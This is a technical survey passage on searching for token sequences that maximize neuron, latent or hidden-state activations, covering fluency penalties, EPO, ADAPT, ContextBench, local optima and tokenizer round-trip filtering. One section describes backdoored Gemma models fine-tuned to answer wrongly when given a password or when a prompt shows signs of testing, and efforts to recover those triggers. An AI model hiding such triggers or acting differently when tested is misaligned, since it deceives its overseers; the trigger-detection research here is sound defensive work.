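GCG always returns real tokens, but they rarely form a text that anyone would write. Cardoso and colleagues describe its usual output as a jumble of languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments. One reason is that very few token sequences are readable. In short passages of ordinary text, a language model has the equivalent of about 40 equally likely choices for each token. By that rough count, there are 40¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ plausible texts of 12 tokens, whereas GPT-2's vocabulary allows 50,257¹² ≈ 2.6 × 10⁵⁶ sequences. Only about one sequence in 10³⁷ is plausible, and an activation loss doesn't favor plausible sequences over the rest. Replacing a sensible word with a fragment improves the loss even if it raises the activation by only 0.01, and the loss places no constraint on tokens that don't affect the target.

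Readability matters most when someone wants to learn what a neuron or latent responds to, because the relevant words may be hard to spot among gibberish.

### Adding a fluency penalty

The probability a language model gives each token measures how plausible the token is. A token's cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is zero if the model is certain of the token, 3.7 if the probability is 1 in 40, and 6.9 if it is 1 in 1,000. Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of the mean cross-entropy over the whole text, so a mean of 3.7 is a perplexity of about 40. A small increase in the mean makes a text much less probable. For example, raising it by one makes a 12-token text e¹² ≈ 163,000 times less probable.

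Thompson and colleagues subtract this average from the activation. Their search maximizes

L_λ(x) = a(x) − λ · C(x), where C(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Here C(x) is the mean cross-entropy, and λ sets the strength of the fluency penalty. The probabilities can come from a different model if it has the same tokenizer, and Thompson and colleagues found that larger models led to texts that were easier for people to understand. The value of λ has to suit the scale of the target. If one latent's activations reach 100 and another's reach 5, the same λ is 20 times weaker relative to the first latent's activations.

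The penalty changes which text has the lowest total loss, and this is a problem when the goal is to reproduce a recorded hidden state. Suppose the original prompt has a squared distance of 0 and a mean cross-entropy of 5, while another text has a squared distance of 0.5 and a mean cross-entropy of 3. With λ = 1, the total losses are 5 and 3.5, so the search selects the wrong text. The original has the lower loss only if λ is below 0.25. Melamed and colleagues saw a similar effect when they searched for prompts that matched a model's outputs. With a fluency penalty, the prompts contained fewer strange tokens but matched the effect of the originals less closely.

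A penalty might still help a search by keeping it from getting stuck in gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to GCG on 50 mostly difficult latents, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher weights led to lower activations across the set. Their method, ADAPT, therefore starts with almost no penalty and increases it as the search proceeds.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

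The best weight depends on the target and on how readable the text needs to be, so it is hard to choose in advance. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the method of Thompson and colleagues, searches with several weights at once and lets the experimenter choose among the results. Suppose it has found three texts:

| Text | Activation | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
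| C | 6 | 5 |

B has a higher activation than C and is more fluent, so there is no reason to choose C. The choice between A and B depends on how much activation the experimenter would give up for fluency. A and B make up the Pareto frontier, the set of texts that no other text matches or beats on both measures. A scores 10 − 8λ and B scores 7 − 4λ, so A scores higher when λ is below 0.75 and B scores higher when it is above.

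With the settings from the paper, EPO works as follows:

1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens and eight weights, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10.
2. For each text, shortlist 512 tokens at each position as in GCG, using the gradient of L_λ.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, each with one random swap from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies to get their activations and cross-entropies.
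5. For each of the eight weights, keep the copy with the highest L_λ. These copies form the new population.
6. Return to step 2, for 300 steps in all.

The same copy can be chosen for several weights. In the example, A would fill the four places with the lowest weights and B would fill the other four. Thompson and colleagues also tried requiring a different copy for each weight, but this worked substantially worse.

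Every 30 steps, EPO restarts from a single text. It draws a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps the text that scores best for that weight, and discards the rest. This makes the frontier much worse at first, but ten steps later the texts are usually better at every level of fluency than before the restart.

A weighted score can miss part of the frontier. A text D with an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 7 would be on the frontier, since A is less fluent and B has a lower activation. But at every weight, either A or B scores higher than D. An experimenter who wants the whole frontier should therefore save every text the search tests, not just the final population.

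### Results on Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues applied EPO to output tokens, neurons and random directions in Pythia-12B. For output tokens, they maximized the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit of any other token. They rejected any text that contained the target word, because otherwise the search often repeated it. For "dog", the text "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" gave a gap of 0.97 at a perplexity of 91 ("animaux" is French for "animals"). Another text, "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", gave a gap of 3.24 at a perplexity of 208. The text with the largest gap, 4.62, had a perplexity of 18,840 and was mostly gibberish.

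They also ran EPO once on each of six neurons. The table compares the highest activation from a fairly fluent text with the highest from any text.

| Layer | Best activation with perplexity below 100 | Best activation overall | Perplexity of the best text overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 156,520 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 3,100 |
| 12 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 14,559 |
| 17 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 7,854 |
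| 22 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 1,666 |
| 27 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 1,559 |

Keeping the text fluent reduced activation much more for some neurons than for others. For the neuron in layer 17, the text "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or" reached 84% of the highest activation. For the neuron in layer 7, the best fluent text reached only 6%. The most extreme text, for the neuron in layer 2, was less probable than it would have been if Pythia had given each of its roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability.

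Thompson and colleagues pooled 60 EPO runs on the neuron that responds to "for example" and similar phrases, and compared them with the 64 highest-activating passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile, the public text collection that Pythia was trained on. Twelve-token passages from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so a cross-entropy of about 4 is ordinary. At that level, the optimized texts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the dataset passages. One of the fluent texts was "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", with a cross-entropy of 3.48 and an activation of 7.34. The highest activation, 10.16, came from "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,", with a cross-entropy of 8.16.

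EPO had less of an advantage on random directions. Its texts had larger projections than the best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile, but only when there was no limit on how unusual they could be. When EPO's texts were limited to a cross-entropy of 6, about two standard deviations above the Pile's average, the dataset passages had slightly larger projections.

### Sparse autoencoder latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B

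The researchers who tried to combine the latents for Wonder Woman and the legalization of drugs also applied EPO to single latents. In GPT-2 Small, their first attempt on the legalization latent produced a mostly readable text with a higher activation than any of 24,576 dataset prompts. Those prompts had 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million in total, which is less than 1% of the Pile sample used for the "example" neuron. A larger collection might well contain a passage that activates the latent more strongly.

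For Gemma 1 2B, another small Google model, they used 20-token texts, eight weights from 1 to 20, and 750 steps with 128 candidates per weight. They also changed how EPO chooses replacement tokens, sampling them in proportion to the model's predicted probabilities and usually from the gradient's shortlist. The latents they tested included ones for animal shelters, the word "quite" and pairs of opposites such as "left and right". The results mostly matched what the dataset examples suggested. One latent had seemed to concern prohibited things, but its optimized texts were mainly about meetings, and the researchers concluded that their first interpretation was probably wrong.

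The fluency penalty favored texts that began with fragments such as "increa" and "secon", because Gemma gave these high probabilities when no words came before them. The researchers solved this by putting the model's standard chat formatting before the text. For the "quite" latent, some of the strongest texts merely repeated the word, so the researchers presented weaker but more readable ones.

Some latents responded only to the last few tokens. A stronger penalty made the earlier tokens more fluent, but they still didn't help explain the latent. With any readable result, a person may look for meaning in words that are there only to lower the cross-entropy.

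### ContextBench and its two variants of EPO

Graham and colleagues built ContextBench to compare such methods on a common set of tasks. It has 205 latents, 500 short stories to edit, and ten models with hidden triggers to find. The detailed latent results cover the 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B. The latents vary in how local or global they are, how often they are active, and how many different words activate them. Each property has three levels, and the benchmark includes at least two latents for each of the 27 combinations.

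The main measure of activation is the highest value at any token divided by the highest value in a set of dataset examples, so a score of 1 matches the best example. Fluency is measured by mean cross-entropy, and the main comparison counts only texts between 3 and 9. The lower limit is meant to exclude repetition and the upper limit gibberish. The upper limit is loose, since 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100 and text such as "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example," would pass.

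Changing one token at a time also makes it hard to keep text fluent. Thompson and colleagues point out that replacing only half of a two-token word makes the text much less fluent. Graham and colleagues therefore added steps to EPO that change many tokens at once.

Their first variant, EPO-Assist, pauses every 50 steps and gives GPT-4o the current texts, ranked by activation, but no description of the latent. GPT-4o writes grammatical paraphrases of the best texts, along with some new texts based on what the best ones have in common. These join the population, and the search continues.

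EPO-Inpainting instead uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to restore masked tokens from the text on both sides. Every 15 steps, the search keeps the 25% of tokens with the highest activations and a random 25% of the others, and LLaDA fills in the rest. The texts in this task are 36 tokens long, so LLaDA would rewrite about 20 tokens each time.

The table shows results for texts within the permitted cross-entropy range. The "GPT-4o alone" baseline received both the dataset examples and an automatically generated description of the latent.

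| Method | Mean activation score | Latents with a text in range | Share of latents on which it beat EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 101 | 60% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 101 | 57% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 101 | – |
| GCG | 2.11 | 80 | 6% |
| Dataset examples | 0.85 | 99 | 4% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 75 | 3% |

All three versions of EPO clearly beat the dataset examples, but the differences between them are small. The 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70% for EPO-Inpainting's 60%, and 47% to 66% for EPO-Assist's 57%. The ranking also depends on how the benchmark measures activation. When Graham and colleagues used the average over all tokens for both the search and the scoring, GCG beat EPO on 68% of the latents, EPO-Assist on 63% and EPO-Inpainting on 60%. They consider the maximum a better choice, partly because the dataset examples were the passages with the highest maximum.

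Some of the optimized texts showed that earlier explanations of latents were inaccurate. One latent appeared to respond to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another was mostly active on the number "1", but its description was misleading. EPO found this, while GPT-4o followed the description and wrote texts that barely activated the latent.

In the story task, the search rewrites one sentence so that a different word becomes likely at the end. For a story about a hiker who reaches a summit, EPO wrote "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which made "injured" more likely than "triumphant". EPO-Assist beat EPO on 69% of the stories. GPT-4o alone beat EPO-Assist on 83% of them, but GPT-4o's instructions included the target word. GCG produced no texts within the permitted range.

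Graham and colleagues checked 20 of the stories by hand and found that EPO had simply inserted the target word in eight of them, and EPO-Assist in two. In another story, about a politician's healthcare plan, the target word was "rash", in the sense of hasty. EPO made the word more likely with a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever.

Using the smaller GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o as the rewriting model made the texts more fluent, lowering their average cross-entropy from 8.46 to 5.38, but it also reduced the average improvement in the target word's logit from 2.18 to 1.71. The version with GPT-4o-mini still won 60% of the comparisons within the permitted range, because more of its texts qualified. Both models are now old, and a current one might avoid some of this trade-off.

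### What a low cross-entropy guarantees

Cross-entropy is good at separating gibberish from ordinary sentences. Five people rated the fluency of 80 edited story sentences for Graham and colleagues, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with low cross-entropy. The sentences came from GPT-4o and all three versions of EPO, so they probably varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

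Perplexity is less reliable for comparing texts that are already readable. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* that repeating a passage lowers perplexity, that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, and that punctuation can change it considerably. Good writing is also not the most probable text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compared human writing with text from beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. The human writing had a much lower average probability per token and rarely fell into the repetitive loops that models consider highly probable.

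*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) shows the same problem with a newer model, OLMo2-13B. Among several sample texts, a repetitive one and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. This makes activation searches harder because activating a latent for a rare subject may require unusual words, which a perplexity penalty discourages.

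A lower limit on cross-entropy, like ContextBench's, excludes the most repetitive texts. ADAPT can also stop applying the penalty once a text is fluent enough, so the search gains nothing by making it more predictable. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines perplexity with the share of word pairs that are distinct, and squares that share to penalize repetition more heavily. "Quite quite quite quite" contains three word pairs but only one distinct pair, so its share is 1/3, which squares to 1/9.

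Even a fluent and varied text may not explain the target. Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters to judge, on a scale from 1 to 5, how clearly optimized texts showed the patterns of 60 latents. Adding a fluency penalty with a weight of 1 to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. Texts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings, even without a penalty (the correlation was 0.645), and texts that activated a latent more strongly than the best dataset example were nearly always interpretable. A stronger activation may therefore be more useful than greater fluency for understanding a latent. However, the raters judged only one penalty weight, so a frontier like EPO's might still include a text that is easier to interpret.

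## Local optima and the choice of starting text

A search that accepts only improvements stops when it reaches a local optimum, a text whose activation no single token swap can raise, even if a much better text exists. Thompson and colleagues found that both GCG and their own method, EPO, often stopped at one. They ran EPO from 60 random starting texts on the Pythia neuron that responds to "for example". The highest activation was 2.4 in one run and 10.2 in another. Among texts with a cross-entropy below 5, each run's highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6. The neuron and settings were the same in every run, so the differences came from the starting text and the random choices made during the search.

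### How a two-word phrase traps a search

Suppose the latent for "San Francisco" in the earlier example also activates slightly on other cities. The experimenter reads its activation at the last token, and the current text ends in "New York".

| Last two tokens | Activation |
|---|---|
| New York | 2 |
| San York | 0 |
| New Francisco | 0 |
| San Francisco | 10 |

Each of the two swaps that lead to "San Francisco" lowers the activation when made alone, so the search rejects both. If "Francisco" were enough by itself, one of the 1,005,120 possible single swaps in a 20-token GPT-2 text would succeed. Because both words are required, the search has to find one particular double swap out of about 480 billion. The gradient gives little help because it estimates the effect of each swap with the other word unchanged.

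The GCG loop described in *Talking Nonsense* can accept a worse text, but it probably wouldn't escape this local optimum. Most of its candidates change earlier words and leave the activation near 2, so the best of several hundred will almost always be one of these rather than "San York".

Graham and colleagues ran a real version of this test. They fine-tuned three copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". They then used EPO and GCG to search for text that made the wrong answers more likely. EPO found the one-word password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither method found the longer passwords, which they attribute to the search getting no reward until the whole phrase is present.

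A different target can sometimes supply the missing reward. Another of their models answered wrongly when the prompt contained a log with signs that someone was testing it. EPO never recovered this trigger by targeting the model's answers. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on hidden states, to detect the trigger, and used the probe's direction as the target. The resulting texts were much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers nearly every time. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, so this method doesn't help when the trigger is unknown.

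### Ways to escape

The usual remedies change different parts of the search.

| Remedy | What it changes | How it could reach "San Francisco" |
|---|---|---|
| Several starts | Where the search begins | One start may already have "San" or "Francisco" in the right place |
| Beam search | How the search builds the text | Once a text ends in "San", the model predicts "Francisco" as a likely next token |
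| Separate populations | Which texts compete | A text ending in "New York" can't displace one from another group that ends in "San" |
| Insertions and deletions | Which changes are possible | Deleting "today" from "San Francisco today" moves the phrase to the end |
| Accepting worse texts | Which changes the search keeps | The search can pass through "San York" |

The simplest way to deal with local optima is to run the search from several starting texts. If one start in five leads to a good text, six independent starts have a 74% chance of finding at least one, and ten have an 89% chance. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of starts. Thompson and colleagues also point out that runs that get stuck in different places produce a more varied set of texts for interpreting a neuron.

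Beam search keeps many partial texts and extends each with likely next tokens. It can build a common phrase such as "San Francisco" one word at a time, but only if it keeps the text ending in "San" for one step while its activation is still zero.

A search can also deliberately accept worse texts. Simulated annealing, a standard optimization method, accepts a drop of size d with probability exp(−d/T) and gradually lowers the temperature T. It would accept the drop from "New York" to "San York" with probability 14% at T = 1, but almost never at T = 0.25.

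Changing several tokens at once avoids the intermediate text. Shabalin and colleagues added this to EPO. In their 20-token texts, each new candidate replaced one token and had a 7.5% chance of replacing each of the others, so it changed two or three tokens on average. One candidate in ten also moved a token to a different position.

Thompson and colleagues found that shortlisting 32 tokens per position instead of 512 made the search converge faster but produced much less fluent text. They suggest starting with a short list and lengthening it later, so that the search can still find improvements after the easy ones run out.

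### How ADAPT works

ADAPT, the method that Cardoso and colleagues designed for sparse autoencoder latents, combines several of these remedies. In their main experiment, it worked as follows:

1. Run three separate beam searches from single tokens. At each step, lengthen the texts with tokens that the model predicts, either at the end or in the middle, and keep the 30 best in each beam.
2. Take the best texts from any step into the main search. Each text stays in the group of the beam that produced it.
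3. At each iteration, choose with equal probability between gradient swaps and swaps sampled from the model's predictions. Make 32 new versions of every text.
4. Score each version by its activation minus a fluency penalty.
5. Reserve two places for each group's best texts. Give the remaining places to the versions that improve most on their own group's previous best.
6. After 25 iterations, return the text with the highest activation.

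ADAPT needs the insertions in step 1 because it reads the activation at the last token. If a latent is active only on "magnet", a beam search that can only append tokens will keep adding the word and end with "magnet magnet magnet". Inserting tokens in the middle improves the context while leaving the final "magnet" in place.

The model-sampled swaps in step 3 supply punctuation and formatting tokens that the gradient ranks too low. They also need no backward pass, so ADAPT can carry 20 texts into those iterations, compared with 10 for gradient swaps.

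Separate groups keep the search from filling up with small variations of one text. A group that improves quickly can still gain extra places, up to twice its proportional share. With 14 places open to competition, the limit is nine.

The fluency penalty starts near zero and grows along an S-shaped curve. At iteration t, its weight is

λ_t = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid))),

where t_mid is the iteration at which the weight rises fastest and s sets how abruptly it rises. With the maximum weight of 3 that Cardoso and colleagues used, and with t_mid = 15 and s = 0.5 as an example, the weight is 0.02 at iteration 5, 1.5 at iteration 15 and 2.98 at iteration 25. The penalty applies only to the amount by which a text's cross-entropy exceeds a chosen threshold. The early search is therefore almost free to use gibberish.

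### ADAPT compared with GCG, BEAST and EPO

Cardoso and colleagues compared the methods on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They chose 81 latents per layer to cover different combinations of the three properties used in ContextBench. The comparison included BEAST, a gradient-free beam search that only appends tokens.

| | GCG | EPO | BEAST | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 50 | 50 | 10 | 25, after the beam start |
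| Texts kept at each step | 6, independent | 6 | 128 | 10 or 20, in three groups |
| New versions of each text | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Length in tokens | 10 | 8–15 | 10 | 10 |

They used two measures, neither of which accounts for fluency. The first is the ratio of the text's activation to the best dataset activation. The second is the activation rank, which is the place the text would take among the top 15 dataset examples, from 1 if it beats them all to 16 if it beats none.

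ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST on 84.0%. GCG beat EPO on 63.2% and BEAST on 56.4%, while EPO and BEAST were about equal. In all six layers, ADAPT's average activation ratio was at least as high as that of any other method.

GCG and BEAST tended to fail on different latents. Many of the latents on which only GCG succeeded were in the earlier layers. This probably explains why ADAPT, which uses both approaches, performed more evenly across the model. GCG rarely succeeded where ADAPT failed.

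These settings imply that GCG tested about 9,600 texts per latent, while ADAPT tested about 12,000 in its main search and more in its beam start. The extra testing may account for part of ADAPT's advantage over GCG, but it can't explain all of it, because BEAST tested about 41,000 texts and did much worse.

EPO's weak result seems to contradict ContextBench, where it easily beat GCG among fluent texts. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that EPO's six texts quickly become near copies with different levels of fluency, whereas their version of GCG ran six independent searches and counted the best. Ignoring fluency doesn't fully explain the reversal, because even without ContextBench's fluency limits, EPO's texts averaged an activation score of 3.33, compared with 2.18 for GCG. The number of independent searches and the choice of where to read the activation may also matter.

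In ContextBench, EPO and its variants also scored higher on latents that respond to many different words than on those that respond to only one, though the difference was smaller for GCG. This fits with searches getting stuck in local optima, because a latent with many activating words gives a search more ways to make initial progress. All the methods did much better on latents that are active over a phrase than on those active on a single token.

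The three raters who compared GCG with and without a fluency penalty also rated ADAPT's texts, and found them significantly easier to interpret. One rater was an author of the paper, and agreement between the raters was moderate.

### How much the starting text matters for latents

To test the effect of the starting text, Cardoso and colleagues compared two of the six texts from which GCG had started in the main comparison. They chose the text that had led to the highest average activation, which the model had generated, and the one that had led to the lowest, which was a string of random tokens. They ran GCG three times from each of the two on 50 mostly difficult latents from the last three layers. The model-generated text did better in 62% of comparisons.

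Final activations also varied by chance. Across the three runs from the same text, the median gap between the highest and lowest final activations was 20% of the best dataset activation. A good starting text improves the odds of reaching a high activation, but it is still worth running the search several times.

The 62% may overstate the benefit of starting from model-generated text. The test used only one text of each kind, and Cardoso and colleagues chose them because they were the best and worst on a set that included the same 50 latents. They also didn't remove ADAPT's components one at a time, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from the beam start rather than the separate groups or the mixture of swaps.

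### ActGCG's starting text and the midway rewrite

ActGCG, the method Akar used to find suffixes that match German-steered hidden states, was much less sensitive to its starting text. Akar normally started from 20 tokens of repeated "x". In another test, Akar started from "Please answer in German" and searched for a separate suffix for each of 30 prompts.

| Model | German replies from "x x … x" | German replies from "Please answer in German" |
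|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

Akar's explanation is that the search optimizes tokens independently and doesn't preserve the phrase's coherence. But there was also little room for improvement, since three of the four models already answered in German at least 29 times out of 30. The German phrase is only four words long, so if the search kept that length, it had far fewer tokens to adjust than in the runs from "x". The test may therefore have changed both the starting text and the number of tokens. It would also help to know how often the phrase works without optimization, because a plain request for German may succeed often enough that the search had nothing to add.

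The single Gemma 2 2B suffix that had to work for many prompts had more room for improvement. Besides GPT-5.5's rewrite halfway through the search, Akar tried another rewriting model and a rewrite after the last step.

| Rewrite | German replies on the 30 new prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, halfway | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, halfway | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5, at the end | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, at the end | 0.0% |

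GPT-5.5's rewrite helped only when the search continued afterward. A rewrite at the end gave about the same result as no rewrite, so readable wording was not enough by itself. Each figure comes from a single search, so a different random seed could change the size of the gap.

Akar suggests that the rewrite works like a restart and leads the search to new suffixes. The loss rose sharply when GPT-5.5 changed the text, then fell over the remaining steps to about the level reached without a rewrite. The search had found a different text that worked on more prompts but, judged by the loss, was not a better optimum.

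One possible reason is that the original suffix fitted its training prompts too closely. It produced German on 90% of them but on only 73.3% of new prompts, whereas the rewritten suffix scored 95% and 96.7%. Wording that resembles an ordinary instruction may carry over better to new prompts. If so, the rewrite improved generalization rather than helping the search escape a local optimum.

### Why the two targets might differ

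The starting text may matter more for a sparse latent because a partly correct text often leaves the latent's activation at zero. In a toy model with hidden state (h₁, h₂), let "San" add (1, 0) and "Francisco" add (0, 1), so the recorded state for the full phrase is (1, 1). If the latent's activation is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5), it is 0.5 for the full phrase and 0 for either word alone.

| Words present | Latent activation | Squared distance to (1, 1) |
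|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 |
| "San" only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0 |

The first correct word doesn't change the latent's activation, but it halves the squared distance. A search that maximizes the activation therefore benefits greatly from starting text that already contains one of the words, while a search that minimizes the distance can find them one at a time. Maximizing the latent's value before the ReLU would solve the problem here, but it may not in a real model, where earlier layers may detect the phrase only when both words are present.

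Akar's loss adds up squared distances over four layers and several positions, so almost any swap changes it at least slightly. This could explain why the starting text mattered so little, but neither Akar nor Cardoso and colleagues tested this explanation. Akar's search also tested 128,000 candidates for each suffix, 80 times as many as GCG tested from each starting text in the latent experiment, and a longer search may have more chances to recover from a bad start. In addition, Akar counted German replies, which can hide differences in how closely two suffixes match the target.

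Results from Melamed and colleagues suggest that the starting text can matter even with a graded target. They used GCG to match the output distributions of 100 known prompts, an objective that can also reward partial progress. In 90% of cases, starting from GPT-4's guess at the prompt gave a closer match than starting from arbitrary tokens. GPT-4's guesses alone did about as well as GCG from arbitrary tokens, so the improvement came from combining a good guess with the search.

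The starting text can also affect what kind of text the search finds. Saini and colleagues searched for prompts that move a hidden state away from an unwanted direction, starting from either random tokens or short instructions. Random tokens tended to produce fragments, while instructions led to more fluent prompts with little loss of effect. For example, the search turned "Let us evaluate this claim purely based on objective evidence" into "Let's examine the process step by step", and the rate of unwanted answers fell from 72.1% to 59.4%.

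A fairer comparison would target a latent and a steered state in the same model, with the same starting texts and number of candidates. It would measure both the final loss and the behavior, so that a high success rate couldn't hide the effect of a poor starting text.

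## Token sequences that change when converted to text, and anomalous tokens

GCG and similar searches operate on token IDs rather than text. Several token sequences can spell the same text, but a tokenizer always converts that text to the same sequence. A search can therefore return a sequence that strongly activates a neuron but can't be produced by typing. Other tokens can be typed but still cause problems because the model almost never saw them in training.

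### How one text gets several encodings

GPT-2 and most later models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Before the model is trained, an algorithm starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair in a text collection into a new vocabulary token. Each merge becomes a rule, and earlier rules take priority. To encode a text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the rules in that order until none applies. The shorter tokens stay in the vocabulary, so a search can place two of them side by side where the tokenizer would have merged them.

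Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, give an example from GPT-2. Two token sequences both decode to "a!=b":

| Token numbers | Pieces | Does typing "a!=b" produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 14512, 65 | a, !=, b | Yes |
| 64, 0, 28, 65 | a, !, =, b | No |

Suppose a search for tokens that activate a latent ends with the four-token version. Anyone with the model's weights can reproduce the activation by entering the four token IDs. But decoding the tokens to text and encoding that text again gives the three-token version. The model then receives one embedding for "!=" instead of two, and "b" moves from the fourth position to the third. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the hidden states at "b" almost surely differ, so the latent may no longer be active.

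Converting tokens to text and back can also move the boundaries between words. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) records a case in which Qwen2.5-7B generated the Chinese tokens for "doctor" (医生) and "attitude" (态度). Encoding the same four characters again gave three tokens, and the middle one was the word for "ecology" (生态). The mean cross-entropy of this stretch, calculated from the probabilities in the paper, rises from 4.2 to 9.9. Text that a search chose partly for its fluency may therefore score as much less fluent under the model once someone types it.

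In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) show how much encoding can affect a model's behavior. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. For each model, they then deleted the merge rules that build the tokens it had failed on. The deletions also changed how other tokens were encoded. "Infrastructure" went from one token to three because its usual merges pass through the fragment "rastructure", and Qwen no longer passed the tests on it. Of the tokens that had passed all three tests, 9.7% in Llama and 6.5% in Qwen now failed at least one.

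### The usual filter and its blind spot

The standard precaution is to decode each candidate, encode the resulting text, and reject the candidate if the token numbers have changed. Even text that a model writes in the ordinary way often fails this test. Yan and Murawaki generated 1,000 texts of each length with each of three models, in English, Japanese and Chinese, and counted the texts that changed:

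| Length in tokens | Llama 2 7B (English) | Swallow 7B (Japanese) | Qwen2.5-7B (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

Fewer than 0.6% of the individual tokens were involved, but a single one is enough to change the text's encoding.

Gradient-guided searches produce far more invalid sequences. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing the robustness of language models, examined 750,000 candidate texts from 3,000 GCG runs. The filter in nanoGCG, a public implementation of GCG, rejected 54.7% of them. The difference is probably because a language model learns from text that a tokenizer has encoded, so it rarely predicts a token that would merge with the one before, whereas the gradient of an activation loss does not disfavor such tokens. Swaps drawn from the model's predictions, like half of those in ADAPT,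 should therefore pass more often. Yan and Murawaki found that between 1.5% and 4.0% of the 64 most probable next tokens would immediately make the sequence fail the round trip.

The older filters check the optimized text alone, so they miss merges with the surrounding prompt. Suppose a fixed prompt ends in "a!" and the optimized text is "=b". Under GPT-2's tokenizer, each part keeps the same tokens when decoded and re-encoded separately, but in the combined text "a!=b" the tokenizer merges "!" and "=". The end of the optimized text can also merge with the chat formatting that follows it.

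*AdversariaLLM* avoids this by encoding the whole conversation and comparing all of it. Its filter rejected 56.4% of the candidates, about 2 percentage points more than nanoGCG's. The extra rejections affected at least some candidates in 94% of the runs, though those runs didn't necessarily end with an unusable text. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filter were invalid. The average is about 4%, assuming the new filter also rejects everything the old one did.

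Boundary merges matter especially when the target lies outside the optimized text. Akar, for example, reads hidden states at the fixed formatting tokens after a suffix. A merge before those tokens shifts them all by one position, so a program that reads activations at fixed positions would compare the wrong states.

### When to check

Filtering every candidate before running the model guarantees that the search keeps only texts someone can type, but it leaves fewer candidates to test. At AdversariaLLM's rejection rate, about 223 of 512 candidates remain, and the search would have to draw about 1,170 to test 512. The starting text also has to pass the filter. If it contains "!" followed by "=", swaps at other positions leave that pair in place, and the filter rejects nearly everything. Filtering can also create local optima, because a better text may be two swaps away and the search can't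 reach it if both of the texts in between fail the filter.

The check takes little time. Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, ran one after every token while Llama 2 7B generated text with a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies the text's source. This took 0.70 milliseconds per token, about 1.2% of the generation time. At that speed, 512 checks would take about 0.36 seconds, although 20-token texts should be quicker to check than their 200-token ones. They compare only the number of tokens before and after, because their watermark depends on each token keeping its position. An activation search has to compare the token IDs, because a round trip can turn the pieces "AB" and "C" into "A" and "BC", which leaves the count at two but changes both embeddings.

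Another option is to re-encode each candidate and test the result. This wastes fewer candidates, and every loss is measured on text that someone can type. But candidates may differ in length, so the program has to locate the target position separately in each one. The tested sequence may also be quite different from the swap whose effect the gradient estimated. In the "a!=b" example, a swap that puts "=" after "!" would remove a token as well as replace one. The re-encoded text occasionally needs a second check, because text normalization or incomplete characters can make it change again.

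Checking only at the end lets the search use any sequence, but GCG's failure rates mean the final text may well be invalid. The experimenter can reduce this risk by saving all the good texts from the run and choosing the best one that passes. Otherwise, the activation to report is the one measured after the round trip, even if it is much lower.

Searches that build text from left to right, such as beam search, need a filter that tolerates temporary failures. Many failures during generation are temporary because one token may hold only part of a character that the next token completes. Yan and Murawaki found that 88% of the tokens that broke the round trip in Qwen2.5-7B, and 82% in Swallow 7B, caused no failure in the finished text. In Llama 2 7B the figure was only 9%. They propose two remedies. The first bans a token as soon as it breaks the round trip, so a beam search that used it could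 never write a character that needs two tokens. The second waits for up to ten tokens and goes back only if the failure persists.

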